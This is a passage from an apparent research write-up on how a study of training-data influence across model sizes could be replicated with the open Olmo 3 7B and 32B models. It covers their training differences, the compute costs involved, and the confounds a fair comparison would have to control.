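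Neither study tested models near 7B or 35B parameters. A 7B model has about 100 times as many parameters as the models Dai and colleagues trained, and a 35B model about 500 times as many. Even at that size, their checks required 270 retrained models and about 5,700 GPU-hours. Sindlinger and colleagues also used small models, with only one run for each amount of data.

### Olmo 3 as material for a replication

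Outside researchers can't fully repeat the original comparison because Cohere's pretraining data is proprietary. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7B and a 32B model that could be used instead. The Allen Institute for AI and its partners released both models with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The larger model has about 4.6 times as many parameters as the smaller, close to the fivefold difference between Cohere's two models.

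The two sizes share most of their training but not all of it.

| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining data | Dolma 3 Mix | Dolma 3 Mix |
| Tokens in main pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| Tokens per batch | 4 million | 8 million |
| Highest learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| Second stage (mathematics, code, questions and answers) | 100 billion tokens | Two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens, then merged |
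| Third stage (long documents) | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |

The team planned to train the 32B model on the whole mix but stopped early, so its training left out about 7% of the tokens used for the 7B model. A replication would have to exclude those documents, which requires knowing the order of each model's training data. It should also use the checkpoints from the end of main pretraining, because the two models' data differ more after the later stages. Even then, batch size and learning rate would differ, so the comparison wouldn't fully isolate the effect of parameter count.

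Open data would remove several of the obstacles. Researchers could count how many documents state each fact, choose questions that are equally obscure for both models, and add every known supporting document to the sample. They could use the same number of curvature blocks for both models, score the same answers in both, and publish raw scores alongside scores per nat. They would also have to account for repeated texts, because the team deliberately repeated some high-quality documents, and removing one copy is different from removing them all.

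The main calculation seems to need only modest compute. Ettinger and colleagues report training speeds of 7,700 tokens per second per GPU for the 7B model and 1,960 for the 32B model. At those speeds, one pass through 2.5 billion tokens would take about 90 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 350 for the larger one. Estimating the curvature and comparing every document with the stored queries would add to this, possibly a lot. *LoRIF* has already applied gradient-based attribution to the 7B model, so part of the groundwork exists.

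Measuring variation between runs would be much more expensive. Main pretraining of the 32B model took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, or roughly $2 million at the team's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. A cheaper start would be to compare influence scores between checkpoints from the two parallel second-stage runs, which had the same main pretraining. This would probably understate the variation between two 32B models trained separately from the beginning. But if the correlation were low even between these two, a correlation of 0.02 between a 7B and a 35B model would be little evidence of an effect of size.
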